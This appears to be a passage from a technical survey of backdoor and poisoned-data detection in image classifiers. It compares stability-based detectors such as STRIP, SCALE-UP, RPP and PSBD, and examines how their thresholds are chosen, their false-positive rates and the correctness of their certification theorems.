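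Flagging examples by distance alone is likely to produce many false alarms. Suppose an attacker flips the labels of the 100 spam emails closest to the boundary, and a defender flags every email within the same distance. If legitimate email is about equally common on the other side of the boundary, the defender also flags about 100 clean emails. Neither Mauri and colleagues nor Bena and colleagues count false alarms when evaluating their defenses, but one result from Bena and colleagues suggests that there can be many. When they treated an example as risky if any indicator marked it, and sent all risky examples to one model, recall on Spambase fell by 0.468, probably because the rule flagged a large share of the correctly labeled spam and left the other models with too little to learn from.

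Zhang and colleagues expected edge dropping to have difficulty with clean nodes that have only one to three neighbors. Such a node has few edges to lose, so its prediction might be unstable even without a trigger. On OGB-arxiv, these nodes had average scores between 0.57 and 0.79, compared with 10.67 for poisoned nodes. The gap was smaller on Texas, a small graph where connected nodes often belong to different classes. Averages there were 0.65 to 1.48 for the clean nodes and 4.10 for poisoned ones. In a separate test on Texas, the detector found 16 of 20 poisoned nodes and raised about 7 false alarms. Hard clean nodes were therefore a minor problem on most graphs but not all.

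*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to separate hard clean images from backdoored ones. It scores each image by its loss, which is high when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. The method starts with ten trusted images per class and gradually adds low-loss images to a clean pool. The model learns from the labels in this pool but uses the remaining images without their labels, so it doesn't learn the backdoor and the poisoned images keep a high loss. Hard clean images also have a high loss at this stage, so no threshold on the loss can separate the two groups.

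Gao and colleagues distinguish poisoned images from hard clean ones by copying the model and training the copy for one pass through all the data, including the suspicious labels. The loss falls almost to zero on the poisoned images, because a trigger is easy to learn, but falls much more slowly on the hard clean images. The defender then adds the images with the smallest drop to the clean pool and discards the copy.

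In Gao and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments, the finished model classified 93.3% of clean images correctly, and the attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 99.4% without a defense. In tests with 20% poison, accuracy reached only about 80% when they left out the step that recovers hard clean images. Treating hard clean examples as poison can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even if the defense stops the attack.

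If the model trains normally on all the labels, the *easy* clean images resemble poison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses low loss as the warning sign because such a model learns the backdoor faster than most clean images. But some clean images also have a low loss, so a fixed threshold again fails to separate clean images from poisoned ones. The paper therefore proposes retraining on the low-loss images, which contain a high share of poison. This strengthens the backdoor and gives even more of the poisoned images a low loss.

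Both solutions rely on the poisoned images sharing a trigger that the model can learn quickly. Randomly flipped labels share no such pattern, so the model has to memorize them one by one, usually late in training, much as it does with hard clean examples. The speed at which the loss falls may therefore help a defender identify false alarms when searching for backdoors, but probably not when searching for flipped labels.

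## Detection experiments in which unusual stability marks the poison

Detectors that flag stable examples began as filters for inputs to a trained model, and researchers later applied them to training data. These detectors disturb an image by blending, amplification, random noise or dropout, and flag it if the model's output hardly changes. Almost all the experiments concern image backdoors.

### Blended images and amplified pixels

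*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with 100 trusted images, one at a time. Blending usually changes the model's prediction for a clean image. A trigger that works on any image should still work on the blends, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. In one MNIST example, a nine-pixel square made the model predict 7, and the model still predicted 7 when the researchers blended a triggered digit with each of 1,000 others.

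STRIP scores an image by entropy. If the model gives one blend the class probabilities y₁, y₂ and so on, the entropy of that blend is

−(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and highest if all classes are equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over an image's blends and flags the image if the average is low. The average reflects how confident the model is about each blend, not whether the blends get the same prediction. If the model labeled half the blends "cat" and the other half "dog", each with probability 1, the average would be zero, just as if it had labeled them all "cat" with probability 1. The score still works if blending lowers the model's confidence on clean images, as it did in these experiments.

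STRIP caught every triggered image in two tests on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photos, when its threshold was set to reject 0.5% of clean images. It did worst on digits marked with a nine-pixel square, missing 1.85% of them at a threshold that rejected 1% of clean digits. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker may evade STRIP with a trigger that works only on images from certain classes.

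*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five copies of each image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum brightness. It scores the image by the share of copies that keep the original's predicted class, and a high share is suspicious. The method needs only predicted classes, so it works on a model the defender can query but not inspect. A proof for a simplified kernel model supports the idea, but only in the limit where the data contain as many poisoned images as clean ones.

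Guo and colleagues then replaced the amplification with random noise of varying strength, which makes the method a version of the noise test. The table gives the chance that a triggered CIFAR-10 image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Amplified pixels | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| PhysicalBA | 96.9% | 97.6% |
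| Label-Consistent | 94.7% | 81.6% |
| TUAP | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| WaNet | 91.8% | 49.7% |
| ISSBA | 94.5% | 42.1% |

Adding noise worked about as well as amplification against BadNets and PhysicalBA, which paste a visible patch onto the image. It failed on WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and on ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. The ISSBA result was below 50%, so triggered images tended to be *less* stable than clean ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that when an invisible trigger is spread over the whole image, its features are less robust to noise.

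### Randomized Probability Perturbation

Lin and colleagues report much better results with random noise. The probability score described in the first section is theirs, and they call it Randomized Probability Perturbation, or RPP. For J noisy copies of an image x, it is

RPP(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

where pₖ is the probability of class k and εⱼ is the noise in copy j. The score is 0 if the noise changes nothing and can approach 1 if every copy moves from one near-certain class to another. Suppose a model distinguishes frogs, trucks and ships, and the attacker's class is "frog". The table shows the three probabilities, in that order, for a photo of a truck with and without the trigger.

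| | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 |
| Copy 1 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Copy 2 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Copy 3 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 |
| Largest change in each copy | 0.02, 0.07, 0.63 | 0.07, 0.82, 0.82 |
| RPP | 0.24 | 0.57 |

On a balanced version of SVHN, a collection of house-number photos, the threshold was about 0.5. A detector using that threshold would flag the triggered truck, even though one of its copies changed class, but not the clean truck.

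Lin and colleagues flag examples with low scores because attackers design triggers to work reliably, but noise still weakens a trigger. In a test of BadNets on balanced CIFAR-10, the model assigned every triggered image to the attacker's class without noise, but only 84.6% of them at σ = 0.5, 77.4% at σ = 1 and 68.3% at σ = 1.5. RPP can still detect triggered images affected by noise, as long as the model's outputs for clean images change more.

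In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues tested RPP and twelve other defenses against ten attacks on a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which one class had twice as many images as each of the others. They made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The noise scale was σ = 1. The table gives the true and false positive rates, in percent, for RPP and three of the other defenses. TED tracks how the model's internal representation of an image changes from layer to layer.

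| Attack | RPP | TED | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.7 / 3.2 | 96.2 / 4.8 | 95.8 / 44.0 | 90.2 / 18.9 |
| Blend | 89.5 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 8.2 | 75.7 / 28.4 | 77.8 / 26.3 |
| Trojan | 89.9 / 12.9 | 76.5 / 12.1 | 55.7 / 38.9 | 20.7 / 10.5 |
| SIG | 93.0 / 4.7 | 88.0 / 12.9 | 99.0 / 40.1 | 88.6 / 30.7 |
| ISSBA | 89.0 / 10.9 | 90.3 / 18.4 | 90.6 / 29.8 | 40.2 / 22.8 |
| WaNet | 90.6 / 8.8 | 88.4 / 11.9 | 85.4 / 21.1 | 10.5 / 33.2 |
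| Sleeper Agent | 93.8 / 24.7 | 89.9 / 13.3 | 32.6 / 4.6 | 17.6 / 10.3 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 87.4 / 4.9 | 86.0 / 13.6 | 76.7 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 24.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 86.7 / 11.2 | 83.9 / 14.0 | 72.4 / 39.7 | 80.9 / 26.3 |
| Narcissus | 95.6 / 16.9 | 90.3 / 14.0 | 60.5 / 17.2 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

Over the ten attacks, RPP averaged 91.2% true positives and 10.8% false positives, compared with 88.0% and 12.3% for TED. RPP's lead is fairly small, and it had the highest true positive rate of all thirteen defenses for only five attacks. Against Blend, which overlays a faint picture on the whole image, TED did better on both measures.

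Detection is weakest against Sleeper Agent, an attack that leaves every label correct. If 500 of 50,000 training images were poisoned, a detector with these rates would find 469 of them and wrongly flag about 12,200 clean images, or 26 for every correct flag. For BadNets, it would wrongly flag about three clean images for every correct flag.

RPP did somewhat better when all classes were the same size, with averages of 94.9% and 9.1%, though the false positive rate for Sleeper Agent was still 16.2%. The method also takes little compute. Training the preliminary model on balanced CIFAR-10 took just under ten minutes on one data-center graphics card, and scoring 50,000 images at 0.016 seconds each would take about 14 minutes more.

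The results for WaNet and ISSBA are hard to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues, whose noise version did no better than guessing on the same two attacks. Part of the difference may be that probabilities contain more information than predicted classes. The models' training may also matter. Guo and colleagues note that WaNet and ISSBA can make a model unusually sensitive to noise, so in their ablation experiments they added a little poison aimed at other classes to make the model respond to noisy images much as a clean model does. Without this correction, noise would change the predictions for clean images more, which would make them easier to tell from triggered ones. RPP may therefore catch these attacks partly because the poison makes predictions for clean images unstable, and an attacker who avoided that side effect might be harder to detect.

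### Prediction shift under dropout

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, disturbed the network instead of the image. They first scored each image by the standard deviation of its top class's probability over several runs with dropout. They expected low values for triggered images, because networks learn triggers easily. On CIFAR-10 this was true for BadNets, but WaNet images sometimes varied as much as clean ones or more, and Adaptive-Blend images varied slightly more than clean training images. Tripling the pixel values as well helped somewhat, but not enough. It further narrowed the gap between WaNet and clean images, and Adaptive-Blend images then varied only slightly less than clean training images.

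Li and colleagues then looked at which class the model predicted. As they raised the dropout rate, the predictions for more and more clean images changed, and in backdoored CIFAR-10 models almost all of these predictions changed to the attacker's class. They call this prediction shift. At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions for clean images shifted, but almost none of those for triggered images did.

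Li and colleagues propose that dropout removes many of the features that distinguish a clean image, so the network relies on connections that training has tied to one class, and that poisoned images strengthen the connections to the attacker's class. As evidence, they compared the network's last-layer features for a clean image and for the same image with a trigger, which were very different without dropout and almost identical with it. This comparison used only one pair of images, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't establish it. A preferred class is also not a sign of poison by itself, since about 60% of the shifted predictions in a clean model went to a single class.

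The final score, prediction shift uncertainty or PSU, compares the probabilities with and without dropout:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − average of P_c(x) over k runs with dropout

Here c is the class that the model predicts without dropout, P_c is its probability, and k is 3. Low PSU values are suspicious. Suppose the model gives a clean cat photo a "cat" probability of 0.95 without dropout, and 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 in three runs with dropout. The three runs have a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the simple score would make the image look very stable, but its PSU is 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. A triggered image with a probability of 0.99 without dropout and 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95 with it has a PSU of only 0.05, although its runs differ more. The flipped label in a narrow pocket causes the same problem for the noise test.

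The dropout rate has to be high enough to shift the model's predictions for clean images but not for triggered ones. To choose it, Li and colleagues use a set of clean images, which need no labels, equal in size to 5% of the training data. They look for a rate at which about 80% of the predictions for this set shift and the percentage that shift in the full training data is furthest below that. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they chose a rate of 0.7.

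The two sets differ because predictions for poisoned images in the training data do not shift. If 10% of the training data were poisoned and none of those predictions shifted, 72% of all training predictions would shift, 8 percentage points below the clean set. With 1% poisoned, the gap would be only 0.8 points, close to the sampling error for 2,500 clean images. At low poisoning rates, the choice therefore depends mostly on the 80% target.

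The next table gives this method's true and false positive rates, in percent, on three datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photos. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, except in the Adaptive-Blend tests, which used 1% or 2%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 10.4 | 98.7 / 20.2 | 98.9 / 8.8 |
| Blend | 100 / 13.5 | 91.0 / 20.7 | 91.9 / 10.8 |
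| TrojanNN | 98.3 / 17.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 | 96.1 / 22.2 |
| Label-Consistent | 99.2 / 13.0 | 94.4 / 20.3 | 83.9 / 3.9 |
| WaNet | 100 / 11.6 | 99.6 / 11.5 | 95.9 / 8.6 |
| ISSBA | 100 / 11.3 | 99.9 / 21.1 | 88.6 / 20.9 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 98.2 / 18.4 | 89.9 / 19.4 | 94.9 / 9.5 |

In the same tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP found only 5.0% of the poisoned WaNet images and 1.4% of the Adaptive-Blend images. Both attacks also add images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model responds to the trigger less consistently. With 5% poison instead of 10%, PSBD's average true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 97.3%, with a low of 89.9% for Blend.

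The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 13.6%, which may be partly due to prediction shift. If dropout shifts predictions for clean images to the attacker's class, clean images already in that class would keep the same prediction and look stable. They make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, so flagging all of them would by itself produce a false positive rate of about 10%. Li and colleagues do not break down the false positives by class, so this is a guess. It probably can't explain the rates of around 20% on GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

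Detectors that examine a network's internal features can raise far fewer false alarms. SCAn, which models how features vary within each class, averaged only 1.3% false positives in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, but it missed every Adaptive-Blend image. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have largely solved that problem. It reconstructs each image's features as a weighted mixture of the features of trusted images with the same label, subtracts the mixture, and looks for a shift shared by many of the remainders in a class. With 30 trusted images per class, it averaged more than 99.5% true positives and less than 2% false positives on each of three datasets. The tests used up to twelve attacks, mostly at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%. Eight other detectors, including PSBD, had lower average true positive rates. A defender who has labeled trusted images and access to the network's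 features therefore has a better option than testing for stability.

### Distance from the boundary or a saturated score

A triggered image may be stable because it lies far from the decision boundary. It may also lie close to the boundary but produce output probabilities so saturated that moderate noise hardly changes them.

Some of the evidence suggests that saturation explains this stability. In one CIFAR-10 test of STRIP, the highest entropy for any triggered image was 0.000000008, while the lowest for any clean image was 0.029. The model's predictions for the triggered images stayed at almost full confidence even after blending. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB. They suspect that the network fits the clean images so closely that its predictions for them hardly change either. In Li and colleagues' tests, SCALE-UP detected 89.9%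 of the poison on CIFAR-10 but only 45.4% on GTSRB.

Saturation can't fully explain the RPP results, because the noise often moved images across a boundary. At σ = 1, almost a quarter of the BadNets images were no longer classified as the attacker's class. On balanced SVHN, about 95% of clean calibration images scored above the threshold of roughly 0.5, which usually means that at least one of three copies changed class. These scores mostly reflect how many copies change class, so they depend on how much of the space around an image belongs to other classes. That is closer to a measure of distance, but an image with one nearby boundary can still be more stable than an image with many boundaries slightly farther away.

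A third possibility is that strong disturbances can make the model assign most images to one default class. Triggered images then look stable if that default is the attacker's class. Prediction shift on CIFAR-10 fits this description well. Lin and colleagues tested whether the choice of target class mattered for RPP. With mild class imbalance and one of the smaller classes as the target, RPP found 99.4% of the BadNets images, with a false positive rate of 7.3%. A bias toward the largest class is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the poison itself could still have made the attacker's class the default.

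Neither Lin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary. The most direct way to test whether the stable images are farther from a boundary would be to run a search such as DeepFool on clean and poisoned training images in the same model.

A test that takes less computation is to divide all the raw scores by a constant, such as 10, before the softmax. This makes the probabilities less saturated without changing any predicted class, and therefore any distance or flip rate. With two classes, suppose noise reduces the gap between the raw scores from 15 to 10 for a triggered image and from 4 to 3 for a clean one. The top probability falls by 0.00005 for the triggered image and by 0.029 for the clean one, so the triggered image looks far more stable. After the division, the falls are 0.087 and 0.024, so the clean image looks more stable. If the outputs for poisoned images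 in a real dataset still varied less after this change, saturation could not be the main reason. The reason might still be a gentler slope rather than a greater distance from the boundary, so the search would still be necessary. Researchers could check for a default class by counting which classes the noisy copies move to.

### Planted triggers and unknown poison

All these detection rates come from triggers that researchers planted and that worked. Lin and colleagues required attacks to succeed more than 90% of the time, and Guo and colleagues required at least 98%. Yang and colleagues required 80% and left out three attacks on two of their datasets that fell short. A trigger that works almost every time is also likely to survive noise, so this selection favors the stability hypothesis. An attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works a third of the time, and the main benchmarks do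 not show how often a detector would find one.

According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), a related problem is that a low poisoning rate can create an effective backdoor without producing a clear statistical signal. The paper is describing detectors that inspect a finished model without its training data, but the dropout-rate calculation above suggests that PSBD has a similar weakness.

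The attacks in a benchmark are not a random sample of real attacks, so an average of 91.2% over ten published attacks does not mean that a detector has a 91.2% chance of finding an unknown poisoned image. Even for familiar attacks, the results depend on the setup. On balanced CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP detected 67.4% of the Trojan images in Lin and colleagues' tests and 92.1% in Li and colleagues' tests. For Blend, the figures were 77.1% and 93.9%.

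A defender can't tell from the number of flags whether the data contain poison. A threshold that flags 5% of clean images would flag 2,500 images in a clean dataset of 50,000. If 100 of the images were poisoned and the detector caught all of them, the total would be 2,595. A detector with a false positive rate of 5.2% would flag about as many images in a clean dataset.

Most benchmarks train the whole network from scratch, but many developers start from a pretrained network and train only its last layers. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested several poison detectors in this setting and found that the characteristics meant to distinguish poisoned images became indistinct. It did not test RPP or PSBD, but both need a model that has learned the trigger well. When Lin and colleagues trained the preliminary model for 20 passes through balanced CIFAR-10 instead of 100, RPP's true positive rate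 for BadNets fell from 98.5% to 88.1%.

In other kinds of model, poison may be marked by unusual instability instead. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. With clean prompts, the model's noise predictions changed little from one step to the next, but triggers made them unstable, so the method flags prompts with unusually large changes. A classifier's outputs should also vary widely on examples whose flipped labels it has memorized, if the input noise is strong enough. A detector that flags only stable examples would miss both the triggered prompts and the flipped labels.

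## Choosing the threshold: guarantees and measured error rates

The detection rates reported so far depend on the threshold. Moving it to catch more poison also flags more clean examples, and a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't find the best setting by trial and error. Some rules for choosing the threshold come with a guarantee about the false positive rate, but measured rates have sometimes been several times higher than the guaranteed rate.

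### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule is to use the same cut-off for every dataset. It needs no clean examples, but the scale of a score can vary greatly between models. For RPP, Lin and colleagues report a cut-off of about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 when the largest class had 200 times as many images as each of the others. Using 0.5 on the imbalanced data would probably flag a large share of the clean images. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) add that a fixed cut-off gives no statistical guarantee if the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap.

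Retraining the same network with a different random seed can change the number of false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports results for a clustering detector on clean CIFAR-10 data across five training seeds. The detector flagged 3.46% of the images with one seed, 3.00% with another, and none with the other three.

Another rule sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean clean score. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to imitate one that has seen only clean data, and flags an example if its score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the clean mean. On CIFAR-10 the mean was −0.5726 and the standard deviation 0.2109, which gives a cut-off of −0.986. The paper describes this as a one-sided test at the 5% level, but only 2.5% of a normal curve lies below −1.96. The one-sided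 5% point is −1.645, which would give a cut-off of −0.920.

This rule works best if the clean scores are roughly normal, as they were in *De-Pois*. RPP scores lie between 0 and 1 and may be distributed very differently. If clean RPP scores had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the cut-off would be −0.19, and the detector could not flag anything.

Flagging a fixed share of the data requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, but the defender has to guess how many examples are poisoned. Spectral Signatures, one of the detectors that Lin and colleagues compared with RPP, flags 1.5 times as many examples as the defender expects to be poisoned. A defender who expects 500 would flag 750. If there had been no attack, all 750 would be clean, and if 2,500 examples were poisoned, the rule could catch at most 30% of them.

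Lin and colleagues score a calibration set of 100 trusted images with the preliminary model and put the cut-off at about the 5th percentile of those scores. This adapts the cut-off to the model and doesn't require guessing how much of the training data is poisoned.

### Flagging one end of the range or both

A defender who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect can flag both unusually stable and unusually variable examples, but doing so either causes more false alarms or catches fewer poisoned examples at each end of the range.

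Suppose clean scores follow a standard normal curve, and triggered images score 2 standard deviations lower on average with the same spread. A one-sided rule that flags low scores with a false positive rate of 5% catches 64% of the triggered images. If the defender splits the 5% equally between the two ends of the curve, the lower cut-off catches only 52%. Allowing 5% at each end brings the detection rate back to 64% but doubles the false positive rate to 10%.

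The two ends of the score range may also need different amounts of noise. RPP's scores for clean images on balanced SVHN were mostly between 0.5 and 1, which leaves little range above them for images with flipped labels. Less noise would lower the clean scores and widen that range, but it could also make triggered images harder to tell from clean ones. A defender may therefore have to run the test twice, with a separate noise scale and threshold for each end.

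### The conformal rule

The quantile rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new score among the scores of trusted examples. Suppose a defender has n clean calibration examples, and a new clean example comes from the same distribution and gets its score in the same way. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls below the kth-lowest calibration score is therefore

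k/(n + 1)

Lin and colleagues find k by multiplying n + 1 by the target false positive rate, α, and rounding up. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the product is 5.05, so the cut-off is the sixth-lowest score. The detector then flags a clean example with probability 6/101, or 5.9%.

The standard version rounds down. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new example the p-value

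p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score)/(n + 1)

and flag it if p is at most α. With the same 100 examples, a new score has to be below the fifth-lowest calibration score. The probability is 5/101, or 4.95%, which stays within the 5% target.

These probabilities are averages over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. Bates and colleagues explain that the false positive rate for one particular set follows a beta distribution. For the sixth-lowest of 100 scores, the rate has a mean of 5.9% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 10%. With 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

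An unlucky calibration set affects every decision, because all the training examples share one cut-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that p-values from the same calibration set are dependent for this reason. In a clean dataset of 50,000 images, the number of flags has a standard deviation of about 1,170, compared with about 53 if the flags were independent.

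A cautious defender can choose a lower cut-off. With 100 calibration examples, setting the cut-off at the second-lowest score gives at least 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than 5%. The average false positive rate is then 2.0%, but the detector also misses more poisoned examples.

### RPP's theorems and the count

Theorem 5.3, one of RPP's two theorems about clean examples, is inconsistent with this count. It gives a lower bound of 1 + 1/(n + 1) − α on the probability that a clean example scores at or above the cut-off. For 100 calibration examples and α = 0.05, this bound is 0.960, but the correct probability is 95/101, or 0.941.

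The proof uses (n + 2 − k)/(n + 1) as the probability that a new clean example scores at least as high as the kth-lowest calibration example, which is too high by 1/(n + 1). With a single calibration example, this formula gives a probability of 1, although the new example has only an even chance of scoring higher. The proof also wrongly assumes that rounding up cannot increase k.

Theorem 5.4 bounds the false positive rate by α + 1/(n + 1), which is 5.99% here. The average rate of 5.94% is within this bound, but the theorem states the bound for a given calibration set, and about 44% of calibration sets would give a rate above it. The theorem is correct that the rate is almost certain to be close to α or lower when the calibration set is very large.

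Lin and colleagues tested the bound with 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. They drew 100 at random for calibration, measured the false positive rate on the other 900, and repeated this 300 times. They report 0.95-quantiles of 4.0% to 5.5% across five levels of class imbalance, so 95% of the runs at each level should have had rates at or below the reported value. But with 100 calibration images, the 0.95-quantile should be about 10%. The five reported values average 5.0%, so they may be mean rates from a rule that rounds down, but this is a guess.

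### False positive rates of up to 31%

Lin and colleagues measured much higher rates when they tested RPP on BadNets with α = 0.05. The table gives the range over different levels of class imbalance. The last column comes from a separate experiment whose calibration set had the same class proportions as the training data.

| Dataset | Main experiment | Matched calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.2–23.9% | 2.9–11.6% |
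| CIFAR-10 | 5.9–29.6% | 3.0–12.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 2.0–31.2% | 1.7–4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 11.6–24.6% | 7.3–13.7% |

The clean training images and the calibration images probably differed in some systematic way, because chance variation in the calibration set can't plausibly explain the highest rates. A set of 100 has about a 0.2% chance of giving a rate above even 15%, and the results are averages over several runs.

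One possible difference is the mix of classes, since the main experiment seems to have used a calibration set with equal numbers from each class even when the training data were imbalanced. A model trained on imbalanced data may respond to noise differently in common and rare classes, so a balanced calibration set can put the cut-off in the wrong place. The lower rates in the last column support this explanation.

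But matching the classes made little difference in the comparison of ten attacks on CIFAR-10. With the largest class 200 times the size of the others, matching lowered the average false positive rate only from 13.0% to 12.4%. Even when all classes were the same size, the average was 9.1%.

The remaining excess may arise because the preliminary model has trained on the images under inspection but not on the calibration images. Work on membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a model trained on a particular example, suggests that this difference affects stability under noise. *LDL* (2022) found that models misclassify training examples less often than other examples under small random noise. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses accuracy under noise to distinguish training examples from others. Clean training images should therefore be more stable than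 equally clean calibration images, so too many of the clean training images would fall below RPP's cut-off.

The effect could be large. If the scores were normally distributed and clean training images scored half a standard deviation lower than calibration images, the false positive rate would rise from 5.9% to 14%, and a difference of one standard deviation would raise it to 29%. The experiment with 1,000 held-out images fits this explanation, because training had used neither the calibration images nor the test images, and the reported rates were close to 5%. A more direct test would compare the scores of clean training images and held-out images in the same model.

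A detector that flags high variability, by contrast, would have a lower false positive rate than guaranteed, but it would also miss more poisoned examples.

A defender could fix the mismatch by adding the calibration images to the preliminary model's training data, so that the model treats all the clean images alike. The defender could also split the training data in half, train a model on each half, and score each half with the model that wasn't trained on it. That should work for backdoors, because both halves would normally contain triggered images. But it would hide memorized label flips, because a model that wasn't trained on a flipped example is unlikely to form a pocket around it.

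### RPP's detectability certificate

Lin and colleagues also state a condition under which RPP should always detect a triggered image:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change that the trigger makes to the image, and p is the probability that the model predicts the attacker's class without noise. q is an upper bound on the chance that noise alone moves the clean image into the attacker's class. The theorem defines ζ as an upper bound on the triggered image's RPP score, but in practice Lin and colleagues use the detector's cut-off as ζ. If σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, ‖δ‖ must be at least 1.62.

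The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class for a triggered image, which seems reasonable for effective attacks. In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, this was true of at least 99.6% of triggered images at every level of imbalance.

The bigger problem is that the proof supports a different conclusion. It shows that the triggered image's score is *at least*

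p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ)

So if RPP detects the image, the trigger must have at least the stated length. The theorem is the converse, that any trigger at least that long leads to detection, but a longer trigger only makes a low score possible. Suppose a trigger of length 2 works only when almost every pixel is exactly right. Nearly every noisy copy then falls outside the attacker's class, and the score is close to 0.99. The trigger meets the condition in the example above, but RPP doesn't flag the image.

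A defender couldn't check the condition, because it depends on the trigger and the attacker's class. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves know both. It is also hard to estimate q from the three noisy copies that Lin and colleagues used. Even if none of the three lands in the attacker's class, the 95% upper bound on the probability of landing there is 63%.

In the certification experiment, Lin and colleagues used BadNets triggers with a length of at least 0.8. They report that RPP certified 98.8–100% of the poisoned images on SVHN, 90.4–99.9% on CIFAR-10, 99.3–100% on TinyImageNet and 84.5–96.7% on ImageNet10. However, these figures appear to be ordinary true positive rates, so they are good evidence that RPP detects such triggers but don't show how often a guarantee applied.

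### CBD, a certified detector of whole models

An earlier certified detector, *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), decides whether a trained model contains a backdoor. It works without access to the training data, so it can't identify poisoned training examples.

CBD takes one image from each class and has the model classify 1,024 noisy copies of each. It calculates the share of copies assigned to each class, averages these shares over the images, and records the largest average. In a clean model with four classes, this value is close to 25%. A short trigger that survives noise raises it by putting a region of the attacker's class near every image. For example, if the model assigns to the attacker's class 40% of the copies of each of three images and 97% of the copies of the fourth, which belongs to that class, the average is 54%.

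To set the threshold, Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 clean models on a small trusted dataset and calculate the same statistic for each as for the inspected model. CBD raises an alarm if the inspected model's statistic is unusually high compared with those of the clean models.

Suppose that for each of the images, at least a share π of the noisy *triggered* copies stay in the attacker's class, and that s is the alarm threshold. CBD then detects every backdoor whose trigger is shorter than

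σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

With σ = 1, π = 0.95 and s = 0.4, the guarantee covers all triggers shorter than 1.90. The proof applies the randomized smoothing bound to the step from a triggered image back to the clean one. If the trigger is short enough, the attacker's share of the votes is still above s at the clean image.

Xiang and colleagues report certified and actual detection rates separately. They tested random triggers with a length of at most 0.75 that worked at least 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, CBD detected 98% of the backdoored models and certified all of them. On TinyImageNet, it detected 72% and certified 40%. With a BadNets patch on traffic signs, it detected 75–90% of the models but certified only 5–15%, because the patch changes the image too much.

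CBD's false positive rate also depends on whether the defender discards the highest values from the calibration models as outliers. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0% when Xiang and colleagues kept all the values and 25% when they discarded the highest 20%. An increase is consistent with their theory for large calibration sets, which allows a rate of up to 24% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) when 20% are discarded.

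### When most flags are wrong

In the earlier training set of 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 6% would flag 450 poisoned examples and 2,970 clean ones, so about 13% of the examples it flags would be poisoned. With the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 31.2%, fewer than 3% would be.

For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. The conformal rule can't achieve that with 100 calibration examples, because even a cut-off at the lowest calibration score flags an average of 1/101, or about 1%, of the clean examples.

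The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure directly controls the expected share of flags that are wrong. Given m examples and a target share r, it finds the largest k for which the kth-lowest p-value is at most kr/m, then flags the k examples with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of wrong flags at or below r, on average over calibration sets.

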